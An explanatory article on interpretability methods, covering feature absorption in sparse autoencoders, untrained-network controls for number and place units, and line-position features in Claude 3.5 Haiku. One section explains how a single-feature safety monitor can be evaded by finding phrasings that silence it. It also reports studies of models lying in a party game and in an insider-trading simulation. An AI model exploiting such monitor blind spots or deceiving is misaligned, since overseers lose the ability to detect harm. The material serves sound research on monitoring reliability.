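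Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present on 25%. The autoencoder's feature for the more common one went silent whenever the rarer one was present, which reduced its recall to 80%. Its precision was still perfect, so examples of its activity would not have revealed the problem.

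In the real model, they checked that the "short" feature carried the spelling information. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated one feature at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, ablating it had little effect. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

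Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with capital "L" and lowercase "l". Bricken and colleagues found one feature for all base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features, but three in a dictionary of 4,096: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encoded text. After a split, someone who finds all the parts can still recover the original concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks complete.

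### Attempts to repair the misses

Chanin and colleagues were deliberately conservative in counting absorptions. They included a case only if the general feature was completely silent and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) extended the measure to cases in which the general feature is only partly suppressed and to cases in which several other features together absorb the general one.

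Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to discourage absorption. Their dictionary of 65,536 features contains smaller, nested dictionaries, the smallest of which consists of the first 2,048 features. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activity using only its own features. If the smallest dictionary contains the general "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature, switching the general feature off on "short" would increase that dictionary's reconstruction error.

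With 40 active features per token, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, accounting for 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that the nested design also makes another error worse. A small dictionary has no room for a separate "short" feature, so it mixes some of w into the general one. Its encoder then reads along s plus a little of w, whereas absorption would subtract w. Adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss makes the two errors partly cancel, which improved results on several tests.

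Preventing absorption does not solve the whole problem, because Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka autoencoders. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, which studies autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. A feature that scores just above the cutoff can be dropped when the wording changes slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. When they paraphrased inputs to GPT-2, features just above the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, while those furthest above it disappeared 0.6% of the time.

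Huang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rose with the number of active features (k) and fell with dictionary size. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.65 to 0.50, and dictionary size made almost no difference. The experiments differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues used GPT-2 dictionaries with at most 12,288 features and averaged the model's activity over each text before testing it. They also defined "rarer" as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Raising k makes features active more often, so this group probably contained different features at each setting. In a larger Gemma model with k held at 64, a fourfold larger dictionary did lower sensitivity slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65.

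Huang and colleagues also tried to make features more sensitive by penalising the autoencoder when a feature active on the original text scores too low on the paraphrase. On new GPT-2 texts, the sensitivity of the rarer features rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but the method did not help in Gemma. Some features should go silent on a paraphrase, such as a feature for a particular word that the paraphrase replaces.

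### A safety monitor built on one feature

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a "harmful request" feature is active, and the feature has a recall of 85%. Misses caused by absorption are systematic, so someone who finds a phrasing on which the feature is silent can use it for ten harmful requests and succeed every time. If the misses were random, the chance of all ten getting through would be about six in a billion. Average recall is therefore a poor measure of how well the monitor would withstand deliberate evasion.

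In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined whether features with deception labels were active when models lied. They gave models a secret role in a party game where lying about the role was the best way to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" were silent in most of the lies they examined, although one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

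The silence of these features doesn't show that they missed their concept, because their labels may be wrong. A feature that responds to text *about* deception wouldn't be expected to activate when a model makes a false statement about its role in a game. A monitor relying on the labels would miss the false statement in either case. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

Using many features at once worked better. In a simulated insider-trading task, plots of all the features' activity separated responses in which the model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The plots may therefore have separated text about carrying out a trade from text declining to do so, even if no feature represented wrongdoing.

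Combining features can recover some misses. The second Arabic feature covered the misses at "al-", and adding the "short" feature to a detector for S-words creates no false alarms, because "short" always starts with S. Other combinations can add false alarms. If ten features together raised recall for Arabic to 90%, but each had a false-alarm rate of 0.02% on different tokens, precision would fall from 81% to about 37%. Combining features also requires finding the right ones, and an absorbed concept may be spread over many words.

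Training a classifier on the features solves the search problem but requires labelled examples, which can also be used to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity directly. The probe has an advantage when a feature has been absorbed, because the activity for "short" still contains s and a probe reading along s will find it. None of the dictionaries Chanin and colleagues tested had first-letter features that matched a probe. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent on kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

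*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception classifiers trained on Gemma-2-27B's features with ones trained on its raw activity. The features gave equal or slightly lower average scores on most datasets, but improved some scores in a setting where deception overlapped with signals related to harm. An autoencoder computes its features from the model's activity, so no set of features can contain information that the activity lacks. Features can still make a concept easier to find when labelled examples are scarce, or help a person understand why a classifier flagged a text.

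## Number and place units found in untrained networks

Some units pass tests of selectivity and invariance even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can measure how often this happens with an untrained-network control, in which they repeat the whole test on a network with the same design but random weights. The control became important in a dispute over "number units", which seemed to show that a network trained to recognise objects also acquires a sense of number.

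### Units that prefer a number of dots

Newborn babies and many animals can judge roughly how many things they see without counting, an ability called the number sense. Monkeys have neurons that fire most for a particular number of dots, even when the animals haven't been trained to judge number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a vision network they had trained to name the main object in each of about 1.2 million photographs.

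They showed the network images with 16 different numbers of items (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30) in three styles. In the first style, all the dots were about the same size. In the second, the total dot area and the average spacing stayed constant, so images with more dots had smaller ones. The third used mixed shapes inside an outline of constant size. There were seven images for each combination of number and style, or 336 in total.

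Nasr and colleagues then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the classifier. This method splits the variation in a unit's responses into four parts: differences between numbers, differences between styles, the interaction (for example, a preference for 4 items in one style and 10 in another), and the remaining variation among images with the same number and style. It gives each of the first three parts a p-value, the probability of differences at least that large if the factor had no effect. The researchers called a unit number-selective if the p-value for number was below 0.01 and neither style nor the interaction had a significant effect.

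By this criterion, 3,601 units (9.6%) were number-selective. Their average tuning curves peaked at the preferred number, fell on both sides and were wider for larger numbers, much like those of neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex. Nasr and colleagues trained a small second network to decide from these units alone whether two images showed the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time on new images, compared with 50% for guessing.

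Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 images per combination. With 20 images, only about 2% of the units were number-selective, and with 80 images there were none. When they gave the same network random weights and tested it with the original 336 images, 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. The average tuning curves of these units also resembled those of the monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu concluded that the original finding resulted from using too few images.

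Finding number units in a random network is a serious problem for the claim that they emerge from learning to recognise objects. That the units disappear when more images are used is weaker evidence than it seems, because the criterion for number units tends to exclude more units as the number of images grows.

### Inferring invariance from a null result

Nasr and colleagues treated a non-significant effect of style as evidence that a unit was invariant to style. But a non-significant effect may only mean there were too few images to detect a difference. Almost no unit will respond exactly the same way to large dots, small dots and triangles, so with enough images nearly every unit will show a significant effect of style and fail the test.

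The table shows roughly how often the analysis would exclude a unit whose average responses to the three styles differ slightly, using a test at the 0.01 level. The variance of these averages is taken to be 0.5% of the variance among responses to images of the same number and style. The table leaves out the test for interactions, which would exclude more units.

| Images per combination | Total images | Chance of excluding the unit |
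|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 7% |
| 20 | 960 | 26% |
| 80 | 3,840 | 93% |

The unit and its response to number are the same in every row. Even if number accounted for 60% of the variation in its responses, the unit would still usually fail with 80 images. A unit would usually pass if number accounted for only 1% of the variation and style for none. So the drop from 9.6% to zero can't distinguish units that represent number well but imperfectly from units that hardly represent it.

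However, using more images does not always eliminate number-selective units. Zhang and Wu also trained a network to name the number of items in images of these three styles. In that network, 68.4% of the units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination. This training rewarded the network for ignoring style, so any remaining effects of style were probably too small to detect even with 4,800 images. The object-trained network had no number-selective units left at 80 images, which is evidence that its units were more sensitive to style.

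*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) shows that the criterion can fail badly with a large image set. The study tested networks on 16,000 images, made for the study, of everyday things such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts. With that many images, a style effect a tenth as large as the one in the table would exclude a unit about half the time. A network trained to classify number did fairly well on the kind of images it had trained on, with an F1 of 0.64 across the 16 numbers, but only 19 of its 37,632 units (0.05%) were number-selective. A network trained only on objects classified number poorly but had 147 such units (0.39%). Counting number-selective units would therefore wrongly rank the second network above the first at classifying number.

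Researchers can avoid this problem by first choosing the largest effect of style they would consider negligible, such as 1% of the variation in a unit's responses. They then estimate the effect for each unit and call the unit invariant only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that limit. With 7 images per combination, the interval would usually be too wide, and the unit should be classed as "undecided". With 80, a truly invariant unit would usually pass. More data then makes true invariance easier to confirm, rather than harder as under the original criterion.

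Researchers can just as easily mistake a null result for invariance in a language-model feature. If they compare a feature's activations on ten English and ten French passages about bridges and find no significant difference, the feature may still respond half as strongly in French. With a million passages in each language, almost any feature would show a significant difference, often one too small to matter. It is more useful to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval.

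### Thousands of tests at once

The expected number of false positives grows with the number of units tested. If none of the network's 37,632 units responded to number, about 1% of them, or 376, would still have a p-value below 0.01. Zhang and Wu's main criticism was instead that 336 images are too few for a network with that many units. But each unit has its own test, and the chance of a false positive in that test doesn't depend on how many units the network has.

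One of the published reviews of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* noted that Zhang and Wu had not corrected for this, and estimated that 1% of the selective units were likely to be false positives. That estimate is too low, because the 1% is a share of all units without number tuning, not of the units that passed the test. Up to about 370 of the trained network's 3,601 selective units (roughly 10%) could be false positives. The reviewer was right that this doesn't change the conclusions, since the trained network had almost ten times as many selective units as chance would produce, and the random network, with about 4,800, had nearly thirteen times as many.

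These figures are averages, and the actual count could be much higher or lower. The layer applies each of its 768 filters at 49 positions, and every unit receives the same images, so an unlucky set of images can produce false positives in many related units at once. The calculation also assumes that responses follow the bell-shaped distribution the analysis relies on, which is doubtful for units that are often silent.

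The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000003. A less strict one limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. One of these corrections is essential with a sparse autoencoder, because testing a million features against a single concept at the 0.01 level would produce about 10,000 false positives, or about ten million with a thousand concepts.

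No correction of this kind removes the number units in the random network, because most of them really do respond differently to different numbers of dots. Images with more dots also tend to have more edges, more covered area or closer spacing, and even random filters respond to these properties. The control is needed because these responses are real but arise without training.

### Sorting units by their peak

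The tuning curves persuaded many readers more than the percentages did. To draw them, Nasr and colleagues defined each unit's preferred number as the one that evoked its strongest average response, averaged the curves of all units with the same preference, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. They used the same 336 images to select the units, find their preferences and draw the curves. This is a form of circular analysis, because sorting the units by preference creates part of the pattern that the curves then show.

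Imagine units that respond to nothing. Each unit's average response to each of the 16 numbers is pure noise, drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some number must still come out highest for each unit. On average, the highest of 16 such values is 1.77, and the other 15 average −0.12. If we group the units by that highest value and average them, we get:

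| Images used to draw the curve | Average at the preferred number | Average at every other number |
|---|---|---|
| Same images used to find the preference | 1.77 | −0.12 |
| New images | 0 | 0 |

After rescaling, the curve in the first row is 1 at the preferred number and 0 everywhere else. Averaging more units only makes the false peak look cleaner, with smaller error bars.

This is a lone spike, however, not a bell-shaped curve. Noise produces a bell-shaped curve only if a unit's responses to neighbouring numbers share some of that noise. Suppose the noise for one number has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise for the next, 0.64 with the one after that, and so on. If the peak response is 1.77, the expected responses one, two and three steps away are about 1.42, 1.13 and 0.91. Selecting the highest value makes the real peak a little sharper, but the average curve still falls gradually on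 both sides. Such shared noise could arise if an experimenter made each image by adding dots to the previous one.

Nasr and colleagues generated their images at random for each number, so shared noise is an unlikely source of their smooth curves. The distribution of preferences is also evidence against noise, which alone would give about 225 units for each of the 16 numbers. In fact, 1,110 units preferred 1 and only 19 preferred 22. A better explanation is that area, edges and spacing change gradually with number, and so do the units' responses to them. This would also explain the random network's bell-shaped curves.

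Even so, the averaged curves make the number tuning look better than it is. Some of the height at each peak comes from the sorting, and rescaling hides how small the peak originally was. Of the 3,601 units, 1,243 preferred 1 or 30, the ends of the range, where a curve can fall on only one side. Some of these units may respond less, or more, as the number of dots rises. Nasr and colleagues classed only 0.5% of all units in the layer as steadily rising or falling, but they required a straight line to fit the curve well, which would miss a unit whose response drops sharply and then levels off.

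Held-out data removes the false part of the peak, just as it removes the bias from scoring cells on the responses used to select them. A noise unit's preferred number in the first images doesn't predict its responses to new ones, so its curve in the new images is flat on average, as in the table's second row, while a real preference still produces a peak. The matching task used new images, so its 81% accuracy isn't circular and shows that the units carried information related to number. But Nasr and colleagues didn't compare this figure with the accuracy of units from a random network.

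The same precaution applies to any plot that orders language-model features by where they peak, such as features for positions in a line of text. Checking the peaks on held-out text would identify those caused by noise, but not those that an untrained model would also have.

### Whether untrained networks have a number sense

Some researchers regard number units in random networks as a discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the same weights but destroys the patterns that training created. Number tuning still appeared. They suggest that the number neurons of untrained animals may arise in the same way, without learning. Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested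 AlexNets with random weights on pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, and found face-selective units.

Zhang and Wu concluded from number units in a random network that the test was faulty, while Jang and colleagues concluded that the layout of a visual system can be enough to produce number tuning. Both groups agree that the units are not evidence of learning. Choosing between the two interpretations requires finding out whether the units in a random network represent number or something that usually accompanies it.

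*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) compared a trained AlexNet with a random, untrained one. Both contained number-selective units across three sets of images, though the trained network's units were more sharply tuned. Both also carried enough information to compare two numbers reliably in ordinary dot images. But when relying on another visual quantity would give the wrong answer, the random network was right 49.9% of the time, close to chance, and the trained one 60.6%.

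This suggests that the random network's success on ordinary dot images depended on quantities that correlate with number. Training on photographs helped, but 60.6% accuracy is far from an abstract sense of number. The experiment also shows that when a trained and an untrained network pass the same test, it is worth looking for a harder one on which they differ.

Other studies tested whether number units affect a network's performance. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023) took a network trained on objects and taught it to classify number. Some units were number-sensitive before this training and kept their preferred number afterwards. Removing these units left accuracy at 99.7%, while keeping only these units reduced it to 25%. The 25% may understate how much number information they carry, because the output layer had learned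 to combine their responses with those of the units that were removed. The 99.7% is clearer evidence that the trained network did not need them to classify number.

Brandes and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger decoded number from an object-trained network more accurately after excluding its number-selective units. Units they had identified with dot images also did not indicate number above chance in realistic pictures. Information about number may therefore be spread across many units, none of which passes a strict test alone. A reviewer of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* made this point in 2020 and suggested training a linear probe on the whole layer.

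Removing number units did have an effect in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021). Nasr and Nieder found units in an object-recognition network that were most active for images with no dots and less active as the number of dots grew. Removing these units made the network worse specifically at judging zero. But an empty image also lacks edges and covered area, so a unit that becomes less active as edges are added would show the same pattern of activity.

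### Place cells in random vision networks

The hippocampus and nearby brain regions contain several kinds of spatial cell. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Many neuroscientists believe that these cells form the basis of an internal map. Luo, Mok and Love argue in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* that any sufficiently complex network would contain units like these cells.

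They built a virtual laboratory room and placed a simulated animal at 289 points on a square grid. At each point, they recorded the view in 24 directions, which gave 6,936 images. They fed the images to several vision networks, some trained on object recognition and others with random weights. None was trained to navigate. The main one, VGG-16, is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

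Many units, including some in networks with random weights, met the criteria neuroscientists use for place, head-direction or border cells. Most responded to both place and direction. Luo and colleagues also trained a linear regression on each network's activity to estimate the animal's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall. The estimates were far better than chance at locations left out of the regression's training data, even when the network's weights were random.

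Place units can appear without training because views from neighbouring points in a room are more alike than views from distant points. A random filter turns each view into a number that changes gradually as the animal moves, and some filters happen to give high numbers in one part of the room and low numbers elsewhere. With thousands of such numbers, a regression can recover the animal's position well.

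To test whether the spatial units were important, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how strongly they met the criteria, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the regression. Accuracy hardly changed, even after they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights reduced accuracy more. Because they retrained the regression each time, the results show that the remaining units also contained information about position, but not which units a finished system would rely on.

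The journal eLife published three reviews alongside the preprint. One reviewer found that the study convincingly supported its claims about cell types. The other two thought that its conclusions about the brain went too far, although one of them agreed that it offered an important null hypothesis. These two reviewers raised several objections:

- **The units may not match real spatial cells.** One reviewer noted that the example head-direction units also varied a great deal with location, which suggests that they respond to a particular object in view. Most head-direction cells in the brain hardly vary with location. Place units that ignored direction, which would be the most convincing parallel, were a small minority.
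- **Real spatial cells survive changes that these units probably would not.** They persist in the dark, when a vision network has no input. If a prominent landmark moves, head-direction cells shift together, including those for directions facing away from it.
- **The room may have been too easy.** Its walls had distinctive patterns that simple visual filters could use to identify a location.
- **Estimating position is not navigation.** A stronger test would have a network find its way around and then remove its spatial units.
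- **The study did not compare the networks with brain data.** To argue that place cells are nothing special, one would have to show that real recordings contain no more or better spatial cells than the random networks do.

The last objection matters most to anyone who uses an untrained network as a control. The control sets a baseline that a real finding has to exceed, and finding some spatial units in a random network doesn't show that the brain fails to exceed it. Luo and colleagues replied that they had not proposed a model of the brain, and that they wanted to show that researchers should test claims about special cell types against simple alternatives. They planned to vary the room and blur the images to match a rodent's eyesight.

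The objection about darkness is a request for an invariance test. In a lit room, a unit that responds to a location and a unit that responds to the view from it would show much the same activity, so a selectivity score can't distinguish them. Turning off the lights removes the view but keeps the location. This separates the property named in the label from what usually accompanies it, as do tests in which number conflicts with other quantities.

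### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A transformer is the kind of network on which current language models are built. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models, an open family of transformers. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the versions differed in which weights were random:

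| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Every weight, with each matrix keeping its trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | The same, except for the trained vectors that the model uses to read in and write out tokens |
| Step 0 | Every weight, as it was before training began |
| Noise control | The input only: the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears |

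For each autoencoder, the researchers used automated interpretation to explain 100 randomly chosen features, then scored the explanations with a method called fuzzing. A language model receives an explanation and passages with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

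In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity were also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower. This fits the finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

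The size of the dictionaries may help explain the narrowing gap. Heap and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 features for every dimension of the model's activity. The smallest model's autoencoders therefore had about 33,000 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while the largest model's had about 262,000. A dictionary of that size has room for a separate feature for every token, and a feature that responds to one token is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues likewise suspect that features in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to score.

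Random networks can have such features because text is already sparse. Only one token occurs at each position, and any given word is rare. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a mostly zero list of values recording which things are present and D holds one direction for each, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder can still find z. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks with a nonlinear step can make their input look even sparser. They left open which effect matters more.

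The trained and randomized models differed in the kind of features they had. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated each feature most and calculated how its total activation was spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

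The noise control's features had consistently high entropy but no meaning that anyone could explain, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The trained model differed in combining high entropy with good explanations. The entropy calculation uses only the strongest examples, so a feature that activates strongly on one token and weakly on hundreds of others would look simpler than it is.

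Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score does not by itself show that the features reflect anything the model has learned. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing beyond what random models contain, and they mention earlier work on chess models in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Their own study covered one family of models and one collection of text.

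### Running the control on a language model

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing features with those from randomized models. The comparison is fair only if the randomized model goes through every step that the trained one did. Researchers need to train a new autoencoder on it with the same settings, select features by the same rules, and use the same language model to write and score the explanations. It is also better to compare against several randomized versions of the model than just one.

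The scale of the random weights matters too. On several measures, the re-randomized models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 models did, probably because re-randomizing kept the scale of the trained weights. A control with the wrong scale could differ from the trained model for reasons unrelated to learning.

Which weights to randomize depends on the feature's label. If all the weights are random, the vectors for two Arabic tokens are no more alike than those for any other two tokens. The model could then easily have a feature for one Arabic token, but we wouldn't expect it to have one for the whole script. If the trained embeddings are kept, the Arabic tokens may already lie close together, so a script feature could appear even though every later layer is random. Randomizing everything tests whether the feature depends on training at all, and keeping the trained embeddings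 tests whether it depends on anything the later layers learned.

An average over 100 features can't show whether a particular feature depends on training. To test one feature, researchers can search the randomized model's dictionary for the feature that best matches the same label, then compare its precision and recall with those of the trained model's feature. The search has to be equally thorough in both dictionaries, because the best match among a million features will look better than the best among a thousand.

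If the random model does equally well, the label may still be accurate. For example, a feature for the word "the" is correctly named in both the trained and random models. But a label such as "deception" is supposed to describe something the model has learned to represent. If a random model has an equally good "deception" feature, the deceptive test passages were probably recognizable from words such as "lie" and "trick". The next test should then use deceptive passages without those words and honest passages that contain them.

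## Tuning curves for line position in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models, unlike the vision networks in which Luo and colleagues found place units, have a task that requires tracking position. Much of their training text, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width, so predicting the next token includes predicting where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, does this. They found features with tuning curves like those of place cells, then altered the model's activity to check whether it uses the information about position.

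### The line-breaking task

Unlike a person, the model can't see how much room is left on a line, because it receives only a sequence of tokens with no character counts. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it the line would reach 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin" and the line would reach only 46 characters, so the model should predict the word.

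The prompt doesn't include the limit. Each earlier line shows only that the limit is at least the length of that line and less than its length with the next word added. To answer correctly, the model has to estimate the limit from these lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

### Ten features that cover the line

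Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. They labelled every token with its character count, the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million learned by a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. A feature's tuning curve plots, for each character count, the feature's average activation over all tokens with that count.

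Ten features have smooth curves that vary strongly with the character count. Each is active on one stretch of the line, and together they cover the whole range. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from roughly 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active. The stretches get wider further along the line, much as monkeys' number neurons have wider tuning curves for larger numbers.

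The ten features divide the line much as a rat's place cells divide a narrow track. Features deeper in the model respond to the number of characters left before the limit. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall.

The widening is hard to interpret because averages over many tokens can't distinguish a broadly tuned feature from a sharply tuned one that receives a noisy count. Probes trained to read the count from the model's early activity had a typical error of five characters, so the model's own estimate is probably imprecise. If the estimate gets worse further along the line, averaging will widen the later curves even if every feature responds to an equally narrow range of estimated counts.

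### The same data as a curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues also analyzed the count without using features. For each of 150 counts, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with that count. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the 150 averages. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. In order of count, the points form a single twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three directions.

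The curve is one-dimensional because a single number, the count, fixes a position on it. It bends through six dimensions because this keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in a small space. On a straight line, count 150 would have to lie 149 steps from count 1, and the model would squeeze those steps together when it rescales its activity between layers. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

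We should interpret the helix cautiously because the simple patterns PCA produces can mislead, as Dyer and Kording (2023) warn neuroscientists in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. If points lie around a circle and their similarity depends only on how far apart they are, their principal components are waves, whatever process made the points. Gurnee and colleagues use this fact to show that squeezing such a circle into a few dimensions produces ripples like the ones in Haiku. We should therefore expect a helix from almost any smoothly changing quantity packed into a few dimensions, so the helix isn't evidence that the model computes with waves.

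### How tuning curves and geometry are related

The decoder formula for a sparse autoencoder shows why the ten tuning curves and the six-dimensional curve describe the same thing. Averaging the reconstruction over all tokens with count c gives

x̄(c) = b + Σᵢ f̄ᵢ(c) dᵢ

where f̄ᵢ(c) is the tuning curve of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The tuning curves are thus the coordinates of a path through the model's activity. A feature whose average doesn't depend on the count shifts the whole path without changing its shape. When Gurnee and colleagues drew the path using only the ten features, it followed the curve of the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near the ten directions.

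The tuning curves can't be recovered from the geometry. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) points out that rotating all the points leaves the distances between them unchanged but can give every neuron a completely different curve. The table shows this for three positions on a line and two sets of three units, where the second set's responses are a rotation of the first's.

| Unit | Start of line | Middle | End |
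|---|---|---|---|
| First set: "start" unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First set: "middle" unit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First set: "end" unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set: flat | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Second set: rising | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Second set: valley | 0.41 | −0.82 | 0.41 |

Any two positions are 1.41 apart in both sets, so a linear probe could read the position equally well from either, but only the first set looks like place cells.

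A sparse autoencoder would favour the first set, because its features can't be negative and its training penalises every activation. Some of the resemblance to place cells therefore comes from the autoencoder, while the six-dimensional curve doesn't depend on any dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, so the ten stretches aren't specific to one dictionary. However, all the dictionaries favour sparse activity.

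Other quantities give less regular curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and plotted features against the year mentioned in a text. Some features responded to the last digit, with a peak every ten years, and others to the decade. It would be a mistake to name a last-digit feature after the year that activates it most, because the year a decade before activates it nearly as much. Features often change from one training run to the next, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest one reason is that when a concept lies along a curve, there are many equally good ways to divide the curve into stretches.

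### Replacing one count with another

Tuning curves and geometry cannot show whether the model uses the count. Gurnee and colleagues first tested this by ablation, setting the main directions of the count curve to zero in one early layer. Prediction error rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

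Their second experiment was more precise. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, where the count is 42, they replaced the activity a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activity at count c. They did this for many values of c, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. The word and its full stop need ten characters, so with a limit of 50 they fit only if the count is 40 or less. Substituting other counts did change whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough.

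The substitution is stronger evidence than the ablation, and much stronger than the tuning curves. Removing activity can damage a model in ways unrelated to the label, but the substitution leaves a normal-looking count in place and gives a prediction of which way the output should move. The main limit is that the experiment used a single prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the model uses the count. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called "boundary heads", compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. These heads respond most when the count is slightly below the width. A single head can give about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but three heads that peak at different distances can together distinguish the two cases.

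The resulting estimate of the characters remaining varies mostly in two dimensions. Ablation and substitution also worked in those dimensions. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

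### Line width as a hidden variable

A tuning curve averages over everything except the property on its horizontal axis. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are all active between about 20 and 45 characters into the line, but under different conditions. One is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active close to the line's width limit. If their activity were plotted against character count alone, all three would look like features for "20 to 45 characters into the line".

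The choice of stimuli can even create a tuning curve for a feature that ignores the count. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on every token in lines wider than 100 characters and 0 on all others. If the same prose appears at all 28 widths, narrow lines supply many of the tokens at low counts and none of those at high counts. The feature's average activation is then roughly as follows:

| Character count | Average activation |
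|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| Above 105 | 1.00 |

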